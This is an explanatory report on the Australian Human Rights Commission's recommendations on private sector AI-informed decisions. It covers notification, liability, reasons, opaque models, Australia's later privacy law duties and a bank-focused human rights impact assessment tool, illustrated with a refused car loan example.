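# The Australian Human Rights Commission's recommendations on private sector AI and human rights by design

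## Which company decisions did the Commission want to govern, and by what means?

The Australian Human Rights Commission (the Commission) is Australia's national human rights institution, an independent statutory body that can recommend laws but cannot make them. From 2018 to 2021 it ran a project on human rights and new technology under Edward Santow, then Human Rights Commissioner. Much of the project concerned artificial intelligence (AI), particularly its use in decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or a welfare payment. The Commission made 38 recommendations, of which Recommendations 9 to 17 deal mainly with companies.

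### The project and its Final Report

The project opened on 24 July 2018 with an Issues Paper. According to Technology Decisions' *AHRC highlights impact of AI on human rights* (2018), the Commission asked what protections people need when AI is used in decisions about their basic rights, in areas such as insurance, social media and criminal justice. In December 2019 the Commission published a Discussion Paper with provisional proposals and began a second round of consultation. It took written submissions, interviewed experts and held roundtables with industry, civil society, academics and officials. In an account in the Asia Pacific Forum's library, the Commission calls this the most extensive public consultation ever undertaken on human rights and AI.

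*Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell, Santow and colleagues, 2021) is dated 1 March 2021, and the Attorney-General tabled it in Parliament that May. Part A proposes a national technology strategy, Part B covers AI in decisions by government and companies, Part C proposes an AI Safety Commissioner, and Part D covers accessible technology for people with disability. The recommendations on companies are in two chapters of Part B. Chapter 6, on legal accountability, contains Recommendations 9 to 13. Chapter 7 contains Recommendations 14 to 17, which mostly propose measures other than legislation.

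### What the law already required of companies

Human rights treaties bind states. Australia has signed seven of the core ones, so it must maintain laws that uphold human rights and give people a remedy when someone infringes them. A bank or a recruitment firm is not a party to these treaties, and a customer cannot sue it for breaching one.

Many countries close that gap with a domestic bill of rights. Australia has neither a federal human rights act nor a constitutional bill of rights. The Australian Capital Territory, Victoria and Queensland have their own human rights statutes, but these cover a private body only when it performs a public function on behalf of government. They may apply to a company that runs a prison for the state, for example, but not to a lender deciding on its own loans.

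Companies have legal duties when they make decisions about people, the most important of which come from discrimination law. With few exceptions, no private or public decision maker may discriminate on the basis of race, sex, age or another protected attribute. The Corporations Act 2001 also requires directors to exercise their powers with care and diligence. Otherwise, as Farthing and colleagues acknowledge, the rules for private decisions are generally lighter than those for government.

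Under the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, states must protect people's rights, companies should respect those rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. Farthing and colleagues write that companies "are obliged" to respect human rights under the Principles. That is strong wording, because the Principles are not a treaty and are not enforceable in court on their own. The firmer legal argument for new duties on companies is that Australia has promised to protect people, including from companies, and may have to legislate to keep that promise.

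### When a decision counts as AI-informed

The Commission wanted to govern only the uses of AI that it calls AI-informed decisions. A decision or decision-making process is AI-informed if an AI technology or technique materially assists it and it has a legal or similarly significant effect for an individual.

The Commission uses "AI" broadly, to cover some plain automation as well as machine learning. One of its case studies is the government debt-recovery scheme that Australians call Robodebt. The scheme compared two records of a person's income and automatically sent a debt notice when they differed, which required no sophisticated model. The government later agreed to refund $721 million to 373,000 people.

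The words "or decision-making process" extend the definition beyond outcomes. A bank that rejects a borrower because of her gender infringes her rights through the outcome. But a tool for predicting reoffending that gives weight to race engages human rights through its process, whatever score a particular defendant receives.

Material assistance is the loosest condition. AI is plainly material when software automates all the key elements of a decision. It is generally also material when a person relies on one data point from the software to decide, but Farthing and colleagues say this depends on context, and they set no threshold.

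The Commission took the phrase about legal or "similarly significant" effects from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, interprets a "legal effect" as one on someone's legal status or rights, such as access to a social security benefit. A "similarly significant" effect has an equivalent impact on the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns wholly automated decisions, but the Commission's definition also includes decisions that a human makes with material help from AI, so a company could not avoid it by having an employee click "approve".

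Three cases show how the conditions work.

- **An automatic credit refusal** meets all of them. Software makes the decision, and the British regulator uses this very case as its example of a similarly significant effect.
- **A marketing email** normally fails on effect. A retailer may let AI choose the recipients and write the text, so the assistance is material, but little hangs on whether a given person hears about a discount on shoes. The answer is less clear if the email advertises jobs or cheap loans and the software leaves out older people. That could well affect their choices, and the definition draws no sharp line for such cases.
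- **A human decision typed in a word processor that uses AI** fails on material assistance, however serious the decision is. This example comes from Farthing and colleagues, who reason that the program only records what the person has decided. If the program instead drafts the assessment and a manager signs it, AI has probably become material. In 2021 that was an unusual thing for a word processor to do, and now it is common.

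The words "for an individual" limit the definition. A harm that is slight for each person but large in total may not meet it, even though Farthing and colleagues warn in the same chapter of collective harm, such as scoring systems that entrench the disadvantage of a whole group.

### The same rules whatever the technology

The Commission meant its definition to direct attention to a set of problems, and did not propose putting it into a statute. This reflects Farthing and colleagues' general preference for technology-neutral laws, which impose the same duties whatever technology people use, over laws about AI. They argue that AI has too many uses for one set of legal principles to fit, that the term is too vague for precise drafting, and that people are affected mainly by how someone uses a technology. They conclude that a law should set the required outcome, such as procedural fairness in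 a certain kind of decision, and leave the decision maker to work out how to achieve it.

Section 6.2 of the Final Report applies the principle to companies, stating that using AI "should not change the legal rules that must be followed". For example, a lender that may not refuse a loan because of the applicant's race may not use an algorithm to do so. In support, Farthing and colleagues cite a 2019 judgment on police facial recognition, in which the High Court of England and Wales observed that existing regulation can cover a new technology and that a separate legal framework is not always needed. The police lost that case on appeal in 2020, so the remark is poor evidence that existing rules are enough in any given field.

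Section 6.2 attaches two qualifications. One applies where AI materially changes the character of the decision-making process. A conventional decision may rest on a limited range of factors, while analysis of large datasets can bring in new ones, and lawmakers may then have to consider whether to permit them. For example, a lender that used to look at income and repayment history might start to use postcodes as well. In its discussion of criminal justice, the Final Report points out that a postcode can stand in for race.

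The other qualification is that new rules may be needed in particular areas where AI is more or less reliable than the alternatives. Some AI diagnostic devices are more accurate than conventional methods, for example, and some facial recognition is less accurate than the alternatives. The Commission went further on facial recognition and other biometric technology, and recommended a moratorium on high-risk uses until specific legislation was in force.

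These qualifications could weaken the principle considerably. New data and better accuracy are among the main reasons companies adopt AI, and Farthing and colleagues do not specify how large a change must be to warrant new rules.

Recommendation 10, which would require companies to tell people about their use of AI, is also hard to reconcile with technology neutrality. The duty would arise only where AI materially contributed to the decision, so a company that made the same decision without AI would have no such duty. Yet in Chapter 4 the Commission calls it "problematic" to create legal rights and obligations based on whether a decision involved AI. Recommendations 11 and 13 fit the principle better because they would hold companies to ordinary legal responsibilities however they make decisions. The principle has lasted, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources now describes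 Australia's approach to AI as building on "largely technology-neutral laws".

### Recommendations 9 to 17

*Human Rights and Technology Final Report • Summary* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) gives the wording of all 38 recommendations. The table condenses the nine that matter here. A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a structured study of how a system will affect people's rights and how to prevent harm.

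| What the Commission proposed | Who must act | Would it legally bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| **9.** Use the government's voluntary AI Ethics Principles to encourage companies to do an HRIA before using an AI-informed decision-making system; issue guidance on how | Australian Government; AI Safety Commissioner for the guidance | No |
| **10.** Require companies to notify people when AI materially contributes to a decision affecting their legal or similarly significant rights | Australian Government, through legislation | Yes |
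| **11.** Presume that a company responsible for a decision is legally liable for it, however it decides, unless there is reason to displace the presumption | Australian Government, through legislation | Yes |
| **12.** Give priority to research on explaining AI-informed decisions | Research centres | No |
| **13.** Make companies obey orders to produce information even when their technology makes that difficult; let courts and regulators draw conclusions against those that fail | Australian Government, through legislation | Yes |
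| **14.** Set up a taskforce to promote human rights by design and advise on voluntary standards, certification and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products) | Australian Government; an independent body to lead | No |
| **15.** Develop a tool to help companies with HRIAs; keep a public register of completed ones | Australian Government; an independent body for the tool | No |
| **16.** Change procurement rules to require human rights protection in the design of AI decision-making tools that the government buys | Department of Finance, in consultation with others | Only those that supply the government |
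| **17.** Issue guidance on human review, oversight and monitoring; advise on incentives for good practice | Australian Government; an expert body | No |

Only Recommendations 10, 11 and 13 would bind companies in general, and all three need an Act of Parliament. This fits Santow's description of the report in the Commission's *Australians Deserve Technology that Protects Human Rights* (2021). He says it is about applying existing laws more effectively, with "some targeted reform".

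In the same release, however, Santow said that the Commission was recommending a moratorium on corporations using "black box" AI to make decisions, meaning AI that does not let anyone see how or why it reached a result. The executive summary of the Final Report also lists a legislative ban on such AI in private sector decisions, along with a practical way for people to appeal. The nine recommendations include neither the ban nor the appeal route. Recommendation 13 is the closest to a ban, but it applies only after a court or other authorised body has ordered a company to produce information.

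The government would have faced stricter duties for its own administrative decisions, including a compulsory HRIA with public consultation. It would also have been barred from making decisions for which it could not generate reasons or a technical explanation. People would have had a right to merits review, in which an independent tribunal generally makes a fresh decision.

### The proposed AI Safety Commissioner

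Recommendation 9 gives work to an AI Safety Commissioner, an office that did not exist, and Recommendations 14, 15 and 17 name the Commissioner as a suitable body to do the work they propose. Part C adds a review of procurement rules to the Commissioner's work, for Recommendation 16. None of the three binding recommendations depends on the Commissioner. The voluntary measures therefore depended most on creating and funding a new institution.

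Under Recommendations 22 and 23, the Commissioner would hold an independent statutory office funded wholly or mainly by the government. The office would build the technical capacity of existing regulators, monitor and investigate trends in AI, advise policy makers, and issue guidance to government and companies on complying with the law. The office itself would not regulate AI. Farthing and colleagues reasoned that a lending regulator, for instance, already understands lending and only needs to learn the new method.

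Submissions disagreed about what powers the office should have. The NSW Council for Civil Liberties wanted system audits with the authority to impose bans or fines. The Digital Industry Group, which represents companies including Google and Facebook, warned against creating a new AI regulator and feared that close monitoring of algorithms would expose commercial secrets. The Commission proposed letting the office investigate or audit in some circumstances, and expected it to use this power sparingly. In support of the office, Farthing and colleagues cite a 2020 Monash University survey in which 87.3 per cent of 2,019 adults favoured a new regulatory body, but that is more than the Commission proposed.

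Australia's closest equivalent to the office proposed in Recommendation 22 is its AI Safety Institute. The government announced the institute in November 2025, and Santow, by then co-director of the UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), welcomed the plan. Weatherall (2026) reported in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* that the government had established it by July 2026. Digital Policy Alert lists functions close to those the Commission recommended: monitoring the technology, sharing insights with regulators, advising on legislation and guiding business. However, Information Age reported that the institute would sit under the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, whereas the Commission wanted an office independent of government in its structure, operations and legislative mandate. The institute's guidance also covers the opportunities of AI, not only its risks.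 The Commission had wanted its office to leave the promotion of innovation to others, reasoning that many companies already had a commercial interest in it and far fewer bodies worked on human rights and safety.

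## What would a company have to disclose, answer for and explain?

Suppose a woman applies online to a bank for a $20,000 car loan. The bank feeds her application and credit report into a scoring model licensed from a software vendor. The model scores her below the bank's cut-off, and the website refuses the loan within seconds. No employee has looked at her application. She earns a good salary but spent three years out of work raising children. She suspects that the model gives people lower scores for such gaps, which are more common among women.

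This is an AI-informed decision as the Commission defines it. Recommendations 10, 11 and 13 would affect what the bank must tell her, whom she can hold liable and what evidence she can get.

### What the applicant can learn today

She already has some rights, because lenders have duties that most companies do not. Under section 21P of the Privacy Act, a lender that refuses her consumer credit wholly or partly because of "credit eligibility information" must tell her so in writing. That term broadly means information from a credit reporting body or information that the lender derives from it.

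Bright Law's *Does a credit provider have to give reasons for refusing consumer credit?* summarises the detailed rules that began in March 2014. A lender's notice to a refused applicant must name the credit reporting body, explain how to see their credit information free for 90 days, and refer them to the lender's complaints process. The lender must send the notice within 10 business days of telling the applicant about the refusal.

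The notice exists so that people can find errors. The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), a separate body, wrote of an earlier version of the rule in *Notification of adverse credit reports* that someone who does not know a credit report counted against her cannot check it. Under section 21T of the *Privacy Act 1988*, she can also ask the bank for the credit eligibility information it holds about her.

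So she might discover that her file contains someone else's unpaid debt. She would not learn from the notice that a model made the decision, or how it treated her years out of work. If the bank had relied only on her application form, section 21P would not apply.

### Telling people that AI was involved

Recommendation 10 would require the bank to tell the applicant that it uses AI to decide on loans. The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted this notice given both before and after the decision, where practical. Notice beforehand would let the applicant choose another lender, and notice afterwards would let her know there was a model to ask about. Neither notice would have to explain why the bank refused her.

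Several respondents to the Discussion Paper supported the duty, including the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, and the law firm Maurice Blackburn. The consultancy Capgemini pointed to the cost of compliance. Microsoft and the Australian Academy of Science supported notification, but also raised possible exceptions or the need for a clearer rule about when it would be required. The underlying worry was that companies would have to send notices about trivial uses of AI.

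The Commission replied that the duty was narrow enough, since it covered only material uses of AI in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. It compared the burden with the disclosures that lenders already make under responsible lending laws. The condition about effects excludes most trivial cases, but "material" excludes much less because it has no set threshold. If the bank's staff made the decisions themselves but read AI summaries of the applications, the bank could not tell from the Final Report whether it had to notify anyone. The comparison is reasonable for a bank, which already sends such documents, but it is little help in estimating the cost for a small employer that has no system for sending them. The Commission gave no estimate of that cost.

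### The disclosure duty that Parliament chose

Parliament has since enacted a weaker duty. The *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024*, which received assent on 10 December 2024, adds rules on automated decisions to Australian Privacy Principle 1, the part of the Privacy Act that governs privacy policies. They take effect on 10 December 2026. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the federal privacy regulator, reproduces the wording. An organisation has the duty if:

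- it "has arranged for a computer program" to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one;
- the decision "could reasonably be expected to significantly affect" someone's rights or interests; and
- the program uses personal information about that person.

The organisation's privacy policy must then state what kinds of personal information its programs use, what kinds of decisions they make alone, and what kinds they substantially help people to make. The OAIC confirms that the organisation has "no obligation to notify" the individual, who has no right to request information or contest the decision. A Western Australian law that took effect in July 2026 goes further. It requires organisations to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how they use the automation, and let people ask for human intervention. But it applies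 to the state's public sector, so it does not help someone refused a loan by a bank.

| | Recommendation 10 | Privacy Act duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology** | AI, broadly understood | Any computer program, even a spreadsheet formula |
| **Role in the decision** | Material | Makes the decision, or is substantially and directly related to making it |
| **Use of personal information** | Not a condition | Required |
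| **Who receives the information** | The affected individual | Anyone who reads the privacy policy |
| **Timing** | Before and after the decision, where practical | No notice tied to a particular decision |

The bank in the example would have to comply. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* gives, as an example of what a policy may have to disclose, software that automatically approves or rejects loans. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* adds that the duty covers decisions made after it begins, even if the organisation collected the data earlier.

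The vendor would probably not have to disclose anything about this loan, because the duty falls on whoever "arranged for" the program to make or assist the decision. The OAIC thinks a firm that develops and hosts software for approving or rejecting customers, but does not use it, may only be operating the program.

Where a person makes the final decision, the words "substantially and directly" matter most. According to the explanatory memorandum, the program must be a key factor in the person's decision. The OAIC gives the example of a domestic violence crisis hotline. A spreadsheet that scores callers, and so largely determines whom staff answer first, meets the test, but one that only calculates callers' ages from their dates of birth does not.

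The Law Council of Australia calls the test "high and narrow" in *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) and warns that organisations could escape it by adding nominal human oversight. The OAIC announced its guidance on 30 September in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers, human approval does not by itself take a system outside the duty. Rountree, Bloch and colleagues note in *Automated decision-making transparency* (2026) that such guidance is not binding but indicates how the regulator will read the law.

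The loan applicant may learn very little from this duty in practice. The Law Council of Australia expects many organisations to publish a generic sentence saying that a computer program may help to process applications, which it thinks would satisfy the duty without giving anyone useful information. It also observes that most people do not read every privacy policy that affects them, and often have to accept the policy to get the service. OAIC research found that 89 per cent of Australians think they should have a right to know when an automated decision that uses their personal information could affect them. Recommendation 10 would have met that expectation much more directly.

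According to MinterEllison's *OAIC ramps up privacy enforcement*, companies that fail to meet the Privacy Act's transparency requirements can face penalties of up to $66,000, which is a small sum for a bank.

### Who is liable for the refusal

If the applicant sues, her most likely claim is sex discrimination. She would first complain to the Commission, which investigates and conciliates such complaints, and could then go to a federal court.

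The bank would be the defendant. The Commission says the general rule is that whoever is responsible for a decision is also responsible for errors in making it, even if a third party caused them. The bank may be able to recover its losses from the vendor, but the applicant should not have to wait while the two companies argue about who was at fault.

Recommendation 11 would legislate this rule as a rebuttable presumption. Once the applicant showed that the bank was responsible for the decision, a court would treat the bank as the liable party unless the bank gave good reason not to. She would still have to prove that the refusal was unlawful. The Commission explains that it wanted ordinary liability principles to apply, although the recommendation's wording, that the company is "legally liable for the decision", could suggest something stronger.

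The proposal changed during the consultation. The Discussion Paper proposed a presumption that whoever *deploys* an AI-informed decision-making system is liable for its use. The Final Report instead applies the presumption to whoever is responsible for *making the decision*, however they make it. In the loan example the bank does both, but it could instead lend through an online platform that ran the model and applied the bank's lending rules. The platform would then be presumed liable under the earlier wording, and the bank under the later wording if the decision to lend was legally the bank's.

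It is less clear what would rebut the presumption. The Commission refers to "strong legal reasons" and leaves the practical scenarios to later guidance. It says complications can arise when a system operates largely autonomously, or when many parties design, develop and use it. But the vendor's fault would not normally be enough to rebut the presumption, because under the general rule the bank remains liable for a third party's errors. A bank might have a better argument if a criminal had tampered with the model, or if another statute made someone else liable.

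Critics of the proposal, including Microsoft and the academics Julia Powles and Will Bateman, argued that existing law was adequate. The Commission largely agreed, accepting that laws on negligence, product liability and discrimination would probably resolve most questions about AI-informed decisions. It recommended the presumption to deal with any remaining ambiguity, but Chapter 6 does not identify a claimant who lost because no such rule existed. For the loan applicant, Recommendation 11 would mostly confirm what the law already provides. It would be more useful where several companies contributed to the decision and blamed one another.

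The Final Report's footnotes list 16 submissions in favour of the presumption and eight against, but these totals are an unreliable measure of opinion. Amazon Web Services is on both lists, with the same page of its submission cited each time. A third footnote lists it among those who wanted liability apportioned fairly between the parties, so its position was probably qualified. The Law Council is listed both as a supporter and among those who thought existing law sufficient.

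Respondents agreed more about developers. Telstra, the software company SAS and several civil liberties groups wanted the presumption to cover only those who use a system or have primary responsibility for operating it. Some respondents added that a developer should not automatically be liable when a customer uses a tool in a way the developer could not reasonably have anticipated. The final wording largely meets this request. A vendor that supplies a credit model does not decide who gets a loan, so the presumption would not apply to the vendor, though it could still be liable under other law.

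In 2022 the European Commission proposed presumptions that would have helped claimants more than Recommendation 11, which helps them identify the defendant but not prove causation. The presumptions were part of an AI Liability Directive for damages claims based on fault. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, courts would have presumed that the breach caused the output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, after saying that it foresaw no agreement.

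### Reasons and opaque AI

The applicant probably most wants to know why the bank refused her. Australian law generally entitles people to reasons for government decisions, but entitles them to reasons for company decisions only in exceptional cases. For example, a telecommunications provider must tell a customer the general nature of its reasons for restricting a service.

The Commission considered two possible duties. A duty to give reasons would require the bank to explain its decision, for instance by telling the applicant that her employment history was too short. A duty not to use opaque AI would require the bank to choose a model that someone could examine to find out how and why it reached a result, but it would not require the bank to tell the applicant anything.

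The Commission raised the possibility of a general right to reasons in the Discussion Paper, and respondents objected on three grounds:

- **Feasibility and cost.** The Australian Industry Group, Telstra and others said that some systems are too complex to yield a useful explanation. Capgemini and the Commonwealth Bank were among those concerned about the expense, which would weigh most on smaller firms.
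- **Side effects.** An explanation might reveal other people's personal information or a company's commercial secrets, and criminals might exploit what it disclosed.
- **Proportion.** Amazon Web Services, among others, considered a general right excessive. Some respondents suggested creating rights to reasons only for the kinds of decision that need them.

Supporters of a right to reasons included Victoria Legal Aid, the AI Now Institute and the NSW Bar Association. They saw it as a way to reduce the imbalance of power between a company and the person it makes a decision about. They suggested that a company could protect sensitive information by disclosing only part of its reasons. The Law Council proposed a "public interest steward" as an alternative or addition to public disclosure.

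The Commission decided against the general right. It accepted that the commercial and technical obstacles were genuine, and reasoned that if a company has no duty to explain a decision made by a person, using AI should not necessarily create one. Existing duties to give reasons would still apply when companies use AI, and the Commission thought more might be justified in particular fields. The chapter is not entirely consistent on this. Its summary says that people affected by private sector decisions should receive reasons, and a diagram labels Recommendation 13 "Legal rights to reasons", although the recommendation does not create such rights.

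Consumer lending is a strong candidate for a specific right because experience abroad weakens the first two objections in this area. Lenders in the United States have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Law Council of Australia points to a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she had a right to a comprehensible explanation, and that disclosing the algorithm would not be enough. If the explanation involved trade secrets, a court or regulator could examine them and decide how much she should see. This is close to the Law Council's idea of a steward.

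Recommendation 12 addresses the technical obstacle by asking research centres to prioritise explainable AI. It would give the loan applicant no rights. The recommendation had strong support, including from industry, and some respondents wanted funding to extend beyond the established centres and to bring lawyers and scientists together.

### When a court demands evidence

The Commission also did not recommend a general duty not to use opaque AI. Civil liberties groups and the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Legal Service in Queensland supported the idea, while the Financial Rights Legal Centre thought it too weak because it would not give people a right to reasons. The Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation and the Commonwealth Bank argued that it would violate technology neutrality. Several respondents also asked why private decisions should become unlawful for being opaque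 when companies seldom have to explain their decisions.

Recommendation 13 is narrower, applying only when a court, regulator or dispute resolution body already has the power to order a company to produce information. Under paragraph (a), the company must comply even if its technology makes that difficult. Under paragraph (b), if the company fails to comply because of its technology, the body may draw an adverse inference about how the company made the decision.

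In the loan case, a court could already order the bank to hand over relevant documents, such as the list of factors in the model, its test results, and approval rates for men and women. The approval rates alone could support a claim that the model disadvantages women as a group, even if nobody can trace how it scored one applicant. An opaque model is a greater obstacle when the dispute is about what counted against that applicant.

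Paragraph (a) begins "for the avoidance of doubt", and much of it restates existing law, but it could still change some regulators' powers. Under the Competition and Consumer Act, for example, a person is excused from complying with a notice to the extent that they are unable to. The recommendation covers technology that makes compliance "difficult", but does not specify what should happen when it is impossible.

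Paragraph (b) would change the law more. Australian courts already apply a rule from *Jones v Dunkel* (1959), in which a widow sued over a fatal truck collision and the surviving driver did not testify. If a party does not present evidence it would be expected to present, and does not explain why, a court may infer that the evidence would not have helped that party. The court may then accept the other side's case more readily, but the inference cannot replace evidence missing from that case.

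The bank, however, could explain that nobody can extract the information from the model. A satisfactory explanation normally prevents the *Jones v Dunkel* inference, but paragraph (b) would allow an inference in this situation. A court might also draw a stronger inference, that the model had penalised the applicant's career gap, rather than merely that the missing evidence would not have helped the bank. The Commission says only that the inference would make a finding against the company more likely, so legislation would have to specify what a court could infer.

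Paragraph (b) might not apply if the bank could not produce the information because the vendor refused to release it. The paragraph covers only failures caused by technology, and the cause here would arguably be the contract between the bank and the vendor. The applicant might then need to subpoena the vendor. The Commission did not discuss this situation, although many companies buy their models from someone else.

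These requirements are much weaker than the moratorium on "black box" AI in company decisions that Santow described when the Final Report came out. Chapter 6 calls such AI "unacceptable" in decisions that affect people's legal or similarly significant rights, but under Recommendation 13 the bank could lawfully keep using an opaque model, though it might lose a case if it could not produce evidence. Few people would pursue a refused car loan as far as a court order, so the pressure on the bank would come mainly from regulators that chose to use their powers.

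## How would human rights be built into a system before it is used?

The refused loan applicant can act only after the bank's model has scored her. Chapter 7 of the Final Report covers an earlier stage, when the bank is still choosing, testing and approving the model. The Australian Human Rights Commission calls its approach human rights by design, which means considering people's rights at every stage, from first proposing a system to monitoring it in use.

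### The four pillars

Human rights by design builds on two older ideas, privacy by design and safety by design. Privacy by design means trying to reduce privacy risks from the start of a project, for example by not collecting unnecessary data. Safety by design is a set of voluntary principles from Australia's eSafety Commissioner that helps online services protect their users. Human rights by design is harder because it covers many rights, which can conflict. For example, a bank needs data on ethnicity to check whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group, but customers may prefer to keep their ethnicity private.

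The Commission took its version from a handbook chapter. Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019), in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, set out four principles, which the Commission calls pillars:

1. Design and deliberation: designers make the system comply with human rights standards. If it poses a high risk, they consult the people it would affect and redesign it until the risk is tolerable.
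2. Assessment, testing and evaluation: developers test the system and its training data throughout its life, and record harmful incidents once it is in use. If the threat to rights is disproportionate, they do not proceed with it in that form.
3. Independent oversight, investigation and sanction: an external body with enough money, expertise and legal power checks that the system really complies.
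4. Traceability, evidence and proof: developers keep design documents, test results and operating logs that outside experts can audit.

When rights conflict, Yeung and colleagues would use the reasoning of human rights courts. A restriction on a right such as free expression must have a basis in law, serve a recognised purpose and go no further than necessary. They consider this a major advantage over ethics codes, which seldom explain what to do when two principles conflict. They admit that software engineering has no tradition of designing for human rights, and they leave much of the method to future research.

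### What became of independent oversight

Yeung and colleagues call the third pillar "essential" because they think market forces give companies too little reason to spend money on compliance. Their model is the "safety case" from offshore oil drilling. An operator identifies the major hazards, plans how to control them, and must persuade a regulator that the plan is good enough. The regulator can reject the plan, and later audits whether the controls work. The operator also has a general duty of care, so it cannot comply just by completing the paperwork. If the same system applied to lending, the bank would have to show a regulator that its model respected applicants' rights before any applicant complained. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that people who prepare safety cases may overlook evidence that a system is unsafe because they set out to show that it is safe.

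The taskforce proposed in Recommendation 14 would only promote good design and give advice. It would consider whether standards should have legislative force, but the Commission did not recommend that they should. The Commission's proposed AI Safety Commissioner would not regulate companies either.

The Commission would probably answer that human rights by design supports the law rather than replacing it. Courts and regulators could still enforce discrimination law, for example, but usually after someone had suffered harm, whereas the third pillar requires companies to prove compliance in advance. The Final Report therefore endorses an approach but omits its enforcement mechanism from the recommendations for companies.

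The government later planned an advisory body of AI experts, which might have done some of the taskforce's work. It has since scrapped the plan, according to *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026).

### An impact assessment, step by step

Human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) are the most developed part of the Commission's approach. Recommendation 15 called for a tool to help companies do them. In 2021, the Commission and National Australia Bank (NAB) began work on one for banks, which they published in September 2023. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights Impact Assessment Tool* (2023) is a 43-item questionnaire with commentary. The bank in the car loan example could use it as follows.

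Two pre-screening questions, which follow the Commission's definition of an AI-informed decision, determine whether the bank needs to do the full assessment. The table shows how the commentary treats various systems, assuming AI is material to the decision.

| Bank system | Full assessment? |
|---|---|
| Scoring credit or deciding who can have a loan, card or insurance | Yes |
| Setting the price of a product | Yes |
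| Collecting debts, giving automated advice or identifying vulnerable customers | Yes |
| Sending a price offer only to a particular group | "May be desirable" |
| Choosing who receives direct marketing | Generally no |
| Running a simple chatbot that links to help pages | Possibly not, though the bank should consider what customers may disclose to it |

The loan model clearly qualifies. It is less certain whether a model that helps a loan officer decide also qualifies, because the commentary describes material AI as having "more than a minor, or assistive, role". A bank might read this as exempting any system that only assists its staff, although the Commission's definition includes material assistance. A bank that decides against a full assessment should record its reasons.

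After describing the system and the people it may affect, the bank examines the training data, including any that the vendor used. It checks whether some groups are under-represented, whether the data reflect historical inequality, and whether there is label bias, meaning bias in the outcomes the model learns from. For example, if loan officers were prejudiced against women, a model trained on their decisions may learn to refuse women too. The bank also looks for proxies, which are data that reveal something about a protected attribute. This check should identify the applicant's years out of work as a possible proxy for sex.

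At the design stage, the bank asks whether a simpler model would do. A complex model is harder to understand and justify, but a simple one may be less accurate for small groups. The bank also checks the error function, the formula that measures how bad each of the model's mistakes is during training. If the formula counted only losses from unpaid loans, wrongly refusing a good borrower would not count as a mistake.

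**Testing.** The commentary names three measures of fairness. In lending, they would work like this:

- Selection parity: the bank approves the same share of applicants in each group.
- Equal opportunity: among applicants who would repay, the bank approves the same share in each group.
- Precision parity: among approved applicants, the same share in each group repay.

A model can rarely satisfy all three measures. Suppose that 80 of 100 older applicants would repay a loan, and 60 of 100 younger ones. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve those 140 people. This achieves equal opportunity and precision parity, but it fails selection parity because the approval rates are 80 and 60 per cent. The bank could raise the younger group's rate to 80 per cent by lending to 20 people who would default, but this breaks precision parity, since only 75 per cent of its younger borrowers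 would repay, compared with all of the older ones. Or it could lower the older group's rate to 60 per cent by refusing 20 people who would have repaid, which breaks equal opportunity. The commentary advises banks to seek diverse views and consider the people affected as well as the mathematics, but it does not tell them which measure to prefer.

Two further questions concern bias, and they roughly follow the legal distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. The first is whether the system scores the applicant lower because she is a woman, which would be direct discrimination. The second is whether it applies to everyone an unreasonable rule that disadvantages women, which would be indirect discrimination. A penalty for career breaks might be such a rule.

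To mitigate a harm, the bank should first try to avoid it, then reduce it, and finally remedy whatever remains. The commentary suggests avoiding sex discrimination by keeping sex and its proxies out of the system. The bank would still need to know the sex of at least some applicants to test whether this had worked. The mitigation section also covers whether the bank tells people about its use of AI, gives reasons and avoids opaque models. The Commission declined to recommend general legal duties to give reasons or avoid opaque AI, but here it encourages banks to do both voluntarily.

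**Remedy.** Finally, the bank considers who internally is responsible for the risk, whether customers can complain, and whether they can still go to an outside dispute resolution body or a court.

The bank does not have to change or abandon the model, whatever the answers are. But under the second pillar, developers would have to stop if the threat to rights was disproportionate.

### Limits of the tool, and signs of its use

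Banks do not have to use the questionnaire, and using it does not protect them from liability. This lack of protection could discourage some banks, because recording a bias problem and launching the model anyway might create evidence for a future claimant.

The Commission says that consulting affected people improves an assessment, but accepts that technical complexity, commercial confidentiality and competition law may restrict what a bank can share. The assessment may therefore leave out the applicant's view. Chapter 7 presents HRIAs as more comprehensive than privacy assessments because they cover the full range of human rights, but the banking tool concentrates on discrimination and remedies and leaves privacy mostly to separate assessments.

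There is little public evidence that banks use the tool. In its foreword, NAB says it will add the tool to its existing reviews of AI projects and hopes people will not see it as "another compliance check box". An older version of NAB's *Our approach to human rights* included a case study about the tool and said the bank would now consider human rights when assessing the risks of AI. The current version, which cites 2026 data, omits the case study, though NAB may still use the tool's questions internally. NAB's *Data ethics* promises transparency about AI in significant decisions and says the bank takes a "human rights-based approach", but does not mention human rights impact assessments. Commonwealth Bank's *Approach to Artificial Intelligence* includes respect for human rights among the bank's principles. Neither bank's principles show that it has completed an assessment.

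The public register in Recommendation 15 was meant to provide that kind of evidence. The web page for the tool, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Artificial intelligence in banking* (2023), does not mention a register, and the tool includes no step for banks to publish their answers or send them to anyone. Unless a bank volunteers the information, its customers cannot tell whether it assessed a model or what the assessment found.

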